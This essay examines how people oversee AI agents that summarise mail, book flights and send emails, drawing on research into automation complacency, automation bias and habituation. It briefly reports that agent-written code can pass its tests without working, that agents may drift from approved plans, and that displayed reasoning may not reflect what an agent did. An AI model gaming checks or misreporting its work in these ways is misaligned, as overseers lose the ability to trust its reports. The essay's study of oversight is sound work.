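# Checking an AI agent's summaries, bookings and emails before acting on them

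## The points at which a person can check an agent's work

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment card. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model turns the user's request into a series of steps, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or filling in a form, and calls a tool for each one. People who delegate a task usually want to do something else meanwhile, so they have to decide when to check the agent's work and what to compare it with.

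Definitions of an agent vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes only common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal the user has set. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test to decide which products to include in their survey of 30 agents. An agent had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, and pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts (in practice, making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions). It also had to change things outside the conversation and cope with instructions that leave details open.

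Checking matters because an agent can change things outside the conversation. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into an email can read it before sending it. An agent with access to the mailbox can send the email before anyone reads it, unless somebody adds a confirmation step, where the agent stops and a person must approve, change or refuse what it is about to do.

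### What a summary, a booking and an email commit

A summary changes what a person believes but involves no payment or message to an outsider, so an error in it does no damage until the reader acts on it. For the same reason, an agent may never ask for approval of a summary. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Chinese technology company Tencent lets its coding agent read files without asking but requires approval before the agent modifies them. That rule is sensible for preventing damage to files, but an agent that misreads something under such a rule carries the error into its next step without asking anyone to check.

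A booking commits the user's money, but the seller may not honor it. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United announced in November 2026 that outside AI agents may not book its flights without its permission. United says it will cancel such reservations without notice, and it gave unintended purchases as one of its reasons. Other airlines have made allowances for AI-assisted purchases, so whether an agent's ticket is valid depends partly on which airline sold it.

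An email makes a commitment to another person, who may clear an afternoon or order a car because of it. The sender can then only write again to correct it. IMDA lists both sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions, and irreversibility matters when deciding where an agent should stop for a person's check. Permissions also limit what an agent can do, so one that can only read a mailbox cannot send anything from it, however badly it misreads the mail.

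### An invented example

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to summarise an email thread about a meeting with a client in another city, book her flight and email the client her arrival time. In the last message of the thread, the client moved the meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. The agent misses the change and writes "Tuesday" in its summary. It then books a Tuesday flight and emails the client that the traveller will land on Tuesday morning.

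The booking matches the summary and the email matches the booking, so a traveller who compares them with each other finds nothing wrong. The traveller can find the error only by checking the original thread. The client may be puzzled by the email and write back, but by then the traveller has paid for the ticket.

### Four points for a check

A person can check the plan before the agent starts, a single action before it happens, the result afterwards, or a sample of many results.

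The plan is the list of steps that the agent proposes to take. It is quick to read, and nothing has happened yet that anyone would need to undo. A person who reads the plan can catch a misunderstood goal, a step that nobody asked for, or steps in the wrong order, such as paying before asking a question. IMDA suggests that letting the person edit a plan may be more productive than asking for a yes or no. A plan cannot reveal a mistake that the agent has yet to make. In the invented case, the plan would have read roughly "summarise the thread, book a flight for the day of the meeting, email the client the arrival time", which contains no error. IMDA also warns that an agent can drift from an earlier plan, so approving the plan guarantees little about what the agent does next. The traveller could still edit the plan to add a step in which the agent shows her the client's most recent message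 about the date before it books anything.

The last chance to check a single action is just before the agent makes a payment or sends a message. The person can compare the proposed purchase or draft with what she wanted and catch a wrong airport, a wrong recipient or a fare far above what she expected. Agents differ in how often they offer this check. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documentation for 30 agents up to the end of 2025, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They counted four browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and three programming tools that ask before they edit files or run commands. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, went ahead on its own once a user had started it. Five of the 30 agents had a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. Some of these details may have changed since.

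Even a confirmation step that works well compares the action only with what the person already believes. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live purchase in November 2026 in which the customer approved one flight and one fare, and Mastercard's system linked that approval to the transaction. The payment would not have gone ahead if the details had not matched. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that the purchase was a demonstration, not a public launch, and that the companies disclosed neither the airline nor the price. This arrangement protects a customer if an agent buys something she did not approve. It would not have helped the invented traveller, because she would have approved the Tuesday flight and the payment would have matched her approval.

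After an agent acts, a person can best check the result in the system of record, the place that holds the true state, such as the airline's reservation or the mailbox's sent folder. The agent's statement that it booked the flight is weaker evidence, and so is its trace, the plans, steps and screenshots it shows of its work. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces in ten of the 30 agents and summarised reasoning in another six, but IMDA cautions that the reasoning an agent displays may not faithfully explain what it did. A person can find a failed payment, a double booking or an email sent to the wrong address by checking the system of record. By then it is too late to prevent the error, but often early enough to limit the damage.

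A person can check only part of an agent's work, even against the system of record. The airline's reservation shows whether the agent booked the flight, and in the invented case it shows a valid seat on Tuesday. To find out whether Tuesday was the right day, the person has to read the email thread, which the summary should have reflected.

When an agent produces more than anyone can read, people can still spot-check it by checking some of its outputs in full. IMDA describes this kind of arrangement at the lowest level of human involvement, where the agent works without approval and people may audit its actions later. Someone who spot-checks can estimate how often the agent goes wrong and notice patterns, such as a tendency to miss the last message in long threads. But spot-checks give little protection against any one mistake. If a firm's agent arranges 200 trips a month and an assistant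 checks 20 of them at random, a trip booked for the wrong day has a one in ten chance of being checked. The assistant also has to compare the bookings with the original threads. If she compares them only with the agent's summaries, she will miss every trip where the booking matches a wrong summary, as it did in the invented example.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

The concern that people stop checking machines came largely from aviation. NASA began running a national incident reporting system on 15 April 1976 (*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). Prinzel (2002) notes in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that pilot "complacency" came to be cited as a contributing factor in numerous accidents and incidents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying difficulty in industrial plants, where engineers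 install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working.

Several of Bainbridge's observations also apply to agents. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so people may struggle to supervise an agent in a watch mode. Operators also monitor badly once the automatic system has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

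The comparison is limited because Bainbridge was writing about control-room operators on shift, whose job differs from that of a traveller who answers one request between two meetings. But the irony is, if anything, stronger for summaries, because a person who asks for a summary to avoid reading the thread can only check it completely by reading the thread.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should and so missing its failures. For example, a driver is complacent if they no longer look at the road signs after their navigation has been right for months. The sign of complacency is the drop in monitoring, whatever the person feels, although the word sounds critical and the older definition that Prinzel gives includes self-satisfaction.

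Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence oneself. For example, an office worker might accept a spell-checker's version of a customer's surname without checking the customer's letter on the desk. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, describes the same idea as over-trusting an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental studies, treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

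*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on experiments with automated aids, defines two kinds of resulting mistakes. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem, and so fails to act, because the machine gave no alert. For example, someone misses a dentist's appointment because their phone gave no reminder, although the appointment card was on the fridge. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice from a machine without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it. For example, a driver follows the navigation system's directions past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

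Commission errors and omission errors are both mistakes a person makes. If the agent leaves the client's last message out of its summary, that missing content is a fault in the output. If the traveller then approves the Tuesday flight because she relied on that summary, she makes a commission error. If she had instead asked the agent to alert her to any change of date, and left the thread unopened because no alert came, she would have made an omission error.

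### Five letters for weighing a check

Whether a check is worth making depends on a few quantities. The table gives invented figures for a household whose agent prepares 100 bill payments a year, with one person looking over each payment before it goes out.

| Letter | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| e | The share of outputs with an error that matters | 2 of the 100 payments have a wrong amount: e = 0.02 |
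| d | The chance that a reviewer catches such an error | She notices 1 of the 2: d = 0.5 |
| f | The share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects | She refuses 5 of the 98 correct payments because she misremembers a price: f is about 0.05 |
| L | The loss if an error goes through | Bank fees and phone calls worth $60 |
| c | The cost of one check, in the same units as L | Two minutes with the bill, at $15 an hour: $0.50 |

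The share of outputs that go through with an error is e × (1 − d), which here is 0.02 × 0.5, or one payment in a hundred. L and c have to be in the same units, whether dollars or minutes, so that they can be compared.

Of the five, d needs the most care because it depends on what the reviewer compares as well as how attentively she reads. In the invented trip, a traveller who checks the flight against the summary has a d of zero for the wrong day, even if she reads every line twice. If she reads the thread to the end, her d is close to one, and c is perhaps a minute or two.

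L depends on when she catches the error. If she finds a wrong day in the summary before the agent books, she only has to correct it. After the booking, the mistake may cost the fare and waste the client's morning. She also can't treat e as a separate risk for each of the three outputs, because if the summary has the wrong day, the booking and the email will almost certainly have it too. Spending two minutes checking the thread before the agent books anything therefore protects all three.

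## Why busy people stop checking

Someone who asks an agent to book her flight usually wants to get on with other work. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people monitor machines worst when they are busy with other tasks. The chance, d, that a reviewer catches an error therefore also depends on how busy she is.

### Attention goes to the other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

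For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (catching about 88% of malfunctions) or low (catching little more than half). For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that participants detected 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes of working with the automation.

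When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. They missed most of them only when they also had to steer a marker and manage fuel. A routine that visibly gets worse every ten minutes may also give people a reason to keep looking that a steady one does not. Most agents probably seem steady to the people who use them, even when their error rate is far from zero.

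The simulated routine failed often, but an agent that manages somebody's calendar may go for weeks without a serious mistake. A 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman is closer to that case because its automation failed only once. According to the same review, people with other tasks were again worse at noticing the failure than people who only had to monitor.

A person can miss a failure because she didn't look, or because she looked and didn't notice it. Eye movements help to distinguish the two. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers who had an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. According to the 2010 review, the controllers who missed a conflict when the aid failed had been looking at the radar display less often. Looking more often would not necessarily help people who look at an error and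 still approve it.

Incident reports show that the same effect occurs on real flights as well as among volunteers at a personal computer. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents between January 1986 and May 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami on 29 December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on, and they did not notice in time that the aircraft was losing height. Such reports cannot show how often distraction leads to trouble, because nobody files one when the crew were distracted and nothing happened.

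The participants in the simulation had to keep watch, because a malfunction could come at any time and nothing alerted them to the ones the routine missed. A person supervising an agent doesn't have to watch it all the time if it asks for confirmation, but she still needs time to open the original thread. If a traveller gets a request to approve a Tuesday flight while she is writing a report, she can answer it with one click and return to the report, or she can take two minutes to read her client's messages. Reading the messages is the part of the check that would find an error, and it still competes with the report for her time.

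### Following advice that is wrong

In the monitoring experiments, people mostly failed to act when the machine gave no warning. Other studies looked at what happens when a machine gives a clear but wrong recommendation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* covers three of these studies that researchers still cite.

In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an engine emergency in a flight simulator. Some pilots had an electronic checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75% of them followed it. Of those with a traditional paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake without any automated advice, so the electronic checklist accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points.

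In another simulator study, published in 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire. All of them acted on it, and 67% later remembered seeing other evidence of a fire, although there had been none. Their response is not so surprising, since a pilot has good reason to act quickly on a fire warning. The false memories are more troubling for anyone who wants to find out whether a check took place. If the invented traveller says she remembers seeing "Tuesday" in her client's email, she may be sincere but have seen it only in the agent's summary.

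Skitka and colleagues (1999) tested both kinds of error in a simpler simulation. When the automated aid failed to report an event, participants missed it 41% of the time. People who did the same work without an aid missed far fewer events, so the aid, though usually right, had made its users worse at noticing what it failed to report. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

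We can't use these percentages to predict how often a person will approve a wrong flight. The experimenters staged the failures, and the size of the effect presumably depends on how plausible the advice is and how hard it is to check elsewhere. The direction of the effect and the kind of person affected do carry over. The 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so an experienced office manager has no obvious reason to think she is exempt. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and training and instructions did not remove automation bias.

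### Saving effort, deferring to authority, sharing responsibility

The review gives three possible causes of automation bias. The simplest is that people save effort. Making sense of a long email thread is tiring, and accepting a recommendation lets people skip that work. They take similar shortcuts in many decisions that don't involve machines.

People may also treat the agent as an authority. If a user believes an agent reads more carefully than she does, she may assume she has misremembered when its answer conflicts with her own impression. She would then follow the agent even when checking is easy, because she sees no need to check.

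The third cause is shared responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than they would alone, because each can count on the others, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. The agent has already read the thread, so the user's own reading feels like a second opinion. If this explanation is right, adding a second human approver may not help much, because each approver can rely on the other as well as on the agent. The review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

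These explanations probably apply together in everyday use, but they lead to different remedies. If effort is the main obstacle, a link to the exact message that contains the date should help. The link would help less for someone who thinks the agent is a better reader than she is, because she would first need to see the agent make mistakes.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, draw on earlier models in which people decide whether to rely on a system by considering how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. They add that people have limited time and mental capacity, so they may accept a language model's answer without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. This is a position paper, and the suggestion about limited capacity rests on other people's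 work rather than a new experiment. It is useful here because it attributes the failure to check to limited time and capacity. A person with ten minutes and twelve things to look at will leave some of them unread, however conscientious she is.

### When it is reasonable to check less

The main objection to the whole idea of complacency, which Moray and Inagaki raised against the early experiments, is that missing a machine's failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch does best by looking often at the ones that go wrong often and seldom at the ones that hardly ever do, so a very reliable machine deserves only an occasional look. Even if she follows this policy perfectly, she will miss some of the machine's failures because they will happen while she is rightly looking at something else.

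The reply is that the logic holds but needs a standard for how often people should check. To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to work out that standard and then find that they check less often. The word "complacency" implies such a standard, though people who use it often don't state one.

One possible standard is to compare what a check saves with what it costs. For the household whose agent prepares its bill payments, looking over a payment saves an average of e × d × L, here 0.02 × 0.5 × $60, or $0.60. It takes $0.50 worth of the reviewer's time. She also refuses five correct payments in every hundred, and if each takes $2 worth of her time to sort out, that adds $0.10 per payment, so the check costs as much as it saves. If the agent improves even slightly, she would be right to stop looking over routine bills, and it would be unfair to call her complacent when an error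 eventually gets through.

Suppose one of the payments goes to a builder and an error would cost $6,000. Even if errors were ten times rarer, at one in 500, the same check would save 0.002 × 0.5 × $6,000, or $6 on average, for the same $0.60. A reasonable person would check the builder's payment every time and leave most of the small bills unchecked. Someone who has drifted into approving both with the same quick click cannot defend herself with Moray and Inagaki's argument, because she no longer checks more when an error would cost more.

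The argument also assumes that she knows how reliable the agent is, which is difficult to learn from a short run of good results. An agent that gets one task in twenty wrong still has about a 36% chance of completing its first twenty tasks correctly (0.95 to the power of 20). If she did not check those tasks, she knows only that nobody has complained yet. Once she stops checking, she has no direct way of noticing that the agent has become less reliable, for example after an update. Checking rarely can be rational, but she still needs some checks to know that the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

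The objection weakens some experiments more than others. The detection rates that Parasuraman and colleagues measured aren't enough on their own to rule it out, because they count caught failures and give little information about how often people looked or how much extra looking would have hurt their performance on the other two tasks. Yet the results are hard to explain as sensible neglect of a reliable machine, since one routine in the constant condition missed nearly half of all malfunctions. The alternating routine switched between low and high reliability, so people in the two conditions probably had similar numbers of failures to find on average, but the alternating group found far more of them while doing the same other tasks.

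The eye-movement study comes closer to meeting the objection because it measured looking directly, but it has no figure for how much looking would have been right. Controllers who looked at the radar less may have looked too little, or they may have looked enough and been unlucky.

Another test is whether people rely on a machine less once it starts failing. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a marker. They could hand the sorting to an automated system. About 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the share did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, one third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing, while the rest apparently relied on it less at some point. Using a machine is not quite the same as failing to check it,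 but people who had based their reliance on the machine's record should have relied on it less once that record was bad.

Moray and Inagaki are right that one missed error proves nothing about the person who missed it, and that the best rate of checking is often well below 100%. But their argument is a much weaker defense for a person who never opens the original before paying for a flight, because checking takes little effort compared with what she could lose, and she usually does not know the agent's error rate.

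### Cognitive surrender

The older experiments used gauges, warnings and radar screens. A language model writes fluently about almost any subject, often in a confident tone whether or not it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people can mistake this fluency and confidence for reliability, and that because a model has so many uses, people may wrongly think it is good at all of them. They mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six cases that a language model had invented. Such examples make it likely that automation bias extends to language models, but measuring the strength of the effect requires experiments.

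*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026), defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited part of a task, such as a multiplication, and keeps thinking about the rest.

Their participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. A similar question would be, "If five bakers ice five cakes in five minutes, how long do 100 bakers need for 100 cakes?" The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100. Participants with access to an assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and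 the tempting wrong one to others, in random order, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without an assistant got 45.8% right. Those with an assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. The next table shows how often people in all three experiments followed the assistant when they consulted it.

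| Experiment and condition | Followed a correct answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The figure of 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have given it anyway. The comparison with people who had no assistant is more reliable, because Shaw and Nave assigned participants to the two groups at random. In that comparison, a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points over all questions. Participants consulted it on only about half of the questions. If having it available made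 no difference on the rest, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points on the questions where they did consult it, which is still a serious effect.

It is less clear that the effect deserves a new name. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns particular errors, while cognitive surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But a follow rate records only which answer a person gave, not whether she copied it without thinking or considered the explanation and found it convincing. That difference matters little to someone deciding whether to trust an approval, and the results fit the older idea of a commission error well enough.

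### Does time pressure make it worse?

Shaw and Nave's second experiment comes closest to a busy person's situation. They gave some of their 485 participants 30 seconds per question and the others unlimited time, expecting those in a hurry to rely on the assistant more.

Participants under time pressure did not rely on the assistant more. They consulted it on 49.9% of the questions and followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% and 74.6% for those without a time limit. Accuracy did fall under time pressure, from 46.9% to 32.6% on questions without an assistant, and it also fell on questions with one. Some of that drop will be due to people running out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as a wrong answer.

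Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. People who worked under the time limit without an assistant got only 32.6% right. An accurate assistant therefore protected its users from much of the harm of being rushed, which is one reason busy people use such tools. But when the assistant was wrong, its rushed users did worse than rushed people who had no assistant.

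The older evidence is about divided attention, whereas this experiment tested a time limit, so the experiment does not show that being busy makes no difference. Its participants had nothing else to attend to during their 30 seconds, while the people in the flight simulation had plenty of time but too much to look at. The experiment does suggest that people rely heavily on a language model even when they are not in a hurry, so finding a quiet moment for approvals may help less than one would hope.

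The traveller's check is also easier than the participants' was. They had to solve the problem about the bakers to check the assistant's answer, while she only has to find and read the right message to check the day of a meeting. People may do easier checks like hers more often. However, she has to leave the approval request to do it, whereas the participants had everything they needed in front of them. All the questions in the experiments were puzzles, and no agent booked or sent anything. Wharton Executive Education (2026) is extrapolating from those puzzles to offices when it presents the findings as significant for anyone managing people.

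The third experiment somewhat supports the idea that people are saving effort. About half of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without reward or feedback. They also answered 64.2% of questions correctly without an assistant, compared with 42.4% in the other group, so they seem to have been trying harder. Because participants received the reward and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The feedback may have worked by showing people that the assistant was often wrong, which would reduce its authority. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers on the questions where they had consulted the assistant.

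### What people say about their own checking

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance is a behavior and should not be confused with trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust an agent and still approve everything it proposes because she has no time, while someone who trusts it completely may check everything because her employer requires it. Surveys of trust or confidence therefore cannot replace observing what people do.

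In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong by design. The confidence of people with the assistant did not reliably fall as they met more faulty answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question, and they were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. An extra ten points of confidence did go with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, but feeling sure of an assistant's answer does not show that you have checked it.

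Participants who said they trusted AI more also followed its wrong answers more often. Trust may have caused this, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so relying on the assistant may instead have led them to report more trust.

Earlier researchers had similar trouble with a questionnaire meant to measure a person's potential for complacency. One of its 20 statements is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. Gawron describes a 2001 study in which 40 students filled it in and then worked with a partly automated simulation. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring the automation, as expected, but they were also worse at a manual tracking task, which had no automation to be complacent about. The students' complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.709) with their scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to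 notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may largely have picked out people whose attention wanders.

Counts of real incidents don't depend on people's descriptions of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and had three language models label those in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. They counted a report only if all three models agreed, and one of the researchers validated the ratings. The number of such incidents has grown as more people use AI. But nobody knows how many unchecked outputs did no harm or caused harm that no one reported, so the database cannot show whether the average user checks less than before.

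People can measure their own checking more easily than researchers can. Someone who uses an agent can go back over its last twenty summaries and count how many times she opened the original messages before acting. If she never did, and some of those summaries led to a payment, she has been relying on the agent without measuring how often it is wrong.

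## Why people approve errors that are on the screen

A person can open the original messages and still miss an error. Suppose the agent in the invented trip had put the client's last message, containing the word "Wednesday", directly above its request to buy a Tuesday flight. The traveller could still have clicked "approve". She may have answered so many similar requests that she hardly takes in a new one. Mistakes may be so rare that she no longer expects any, or she may read the word "Wednesday" without connecting it to the flight.

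### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. Much of the evidence comes from security warnings in web browsers. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, tracked more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right website.

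People do not ignore every warning, as Akhawe and Felt concluded from the low rates for malicious software. The differences among Chrome's SSL warnings fit habituation better. The most common error, a certificate from an issuer that the browser did not trust, caused 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and people clicked through 57% of those. People also responded fastest to the most common error. But frequency may not be the only reason. A website with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular visitors may have learned that nothing bad happens, while an expired certificate can surprise people on a website that worked the day before.

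Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, measured the response more directly with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed.

Two years later, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) extended the experiment to a five-day working week. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and each appeared four times a day. Brain activity and the number of times people's eyes rested on a warning both fell after the second exposure, then fell further over the week. Attention partly recovered between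 days, but not enough to stop the decline.

An earlier study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar decline for images of ordinary software, although it was steeper for security warnings. The researchers attribute the decline to how the brain works, not to laziness or carelessness. If they are right, resolving to pay more attention will probably not be enough to prevent it.

But brain scans can't show how many bad decisions follow. The participants were only looking at pictures, and people can process a familiar picture with less effort without missing anything in it, as most drivers do with a stop sign. Two studies that Vance and colleagues summarise tested situations closer to an approval request. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box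 more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. Sunshine and colleagues found that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed.

Requests from an agent keep the same layout, and only a few details differ. A wrong day in a familiar box is the kind of change that most of Bravo-Lillo's participants missed at first. The evidence applies much more to an office manager who answers forty requests a day than to someone who approves one flight a month, who may hardly be habituated at all.

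### Rare errors

A good agent makes few mistakes, so most requests a person reads contain none. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when searching for them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it in visual search, the kind of task airport staff do when they check luggage X-rays for weapons.

Part of the effect may come from a sensible response to false alarms. Suppose a reviewer catches 97% of errors and wrongly refuses 2% of correct outputs. If the agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong, then in 1,000 requests she refuses about 48 wrong outputs and 19 correct ones, so 72% of her refusals are justified. If the agent gets only one output in 500 wrong, she refuses about two wrong outputs and 20 correct ones, so only 9% of her refusals are justified, even though she reads just as carefully.

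Each time she objects, she has to investigate, and ten times out of eleven she finds that the agent was right. She will probably start trusting the agent when she is unsure. That lowers f, but it also lowers d, because some errors she used to question will now seem like false alarms.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how much an error costs. Suppose she relaxes until she catches 70% of errors and refuses only 0.2% of correct outputs, and each wrong refusal costs her $2 in time. If each missed error costs $60, as with the household's bills, missed errors and wrong refusals together cost about $40 per 1,000 requests, compared with $44 when she was strict. If each missed error costs $6,000, as with the builder's payment, the total is about $3,600, compared with $400 when she was strict. But if she gets into the habit of relaxing on a thousand small bills, where it saves money, she will still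 have that habit when the builder's invoice arrives.

A test that Anthropic ran on its programming agent, Claude Code, gives some idea of how low d can fall. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was testing. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

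The drop over a session looks like habituation, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random point. The low rate early in a session needs another explanation. Testers may have missed the command because it was the only one planted among many ordinary prompts, and they may also have cared less because they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result in support of a feature that replaces most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in a poor human score. Even if people did three times as well on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

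### Looking without seeing

The air traffic controllers who missed conflicts in the eye-movement study had looked at the radar less. Other people look at the right information and still miss what it means. In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008), an automated aid diagnosed faults for people operating a simulated system. Some operators accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened the information that contradicted it.

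People who approve an aid's error despite contradictory readings may have looked at the readings while thinking about something else, or compared them too hastily to notice the contradiction. Or they may have noticed it and decided that the aid was probably right. How long they looked at the contradictory information helps distinguish these explanations. A very short look suggests that they hardly processed it, while a long look followed by approval suggests that they saw the conflict and explained it away. Timing isn't conclusive, because someone who has already decided to trust the aid will also look only briefly. The quick responses to the most common SSL warning are ambiguous for the same reason.

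A record of someone's clicks is therefore weaker evidence of checking than it seems. If the traveller's mailbox shows that she opened the client's thread before approving the flight, she had the chance to catch the error, but she may not have compared the two dates. Her own memory may not help much either, given the pilots' false memories in the engine-fire experiment.

The traveller is most likely to catch the wrong day if she opens the thread to find out when the meeting is. If she has just read "Tuesday" in the agent's summary and opens the thread to confirm it, she may stop at the first message that says Tuesday, the client's original invitation. She then has no reason to read on to the later message, because she has already found what she was looking for.

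### Shortcuts that experienced users take

People who use agents every day also develop shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But tests only cover what somebody thought to test, and earlier research has found agent-written code that passes its tests and still doesn't work.

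Both shortcuts have close equivalents in office work. Somebody who approves a sensible plan may feel that she has already approved the flight, and somebody who sees an airline's confirmation number may take it as proof that the booking is right, when it proves only that the booking exists. Because each person has actually checked something, the approval probably feels more justified than it is.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is reasonable when time is short. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. They also can't show how common the shortcuts are, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the researchers found participants through their own contacts and those people's contacts. But if experienced developers, who know better than most people how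 agents fail, take these shortcuts, experience alone is unlikely to prevent them.

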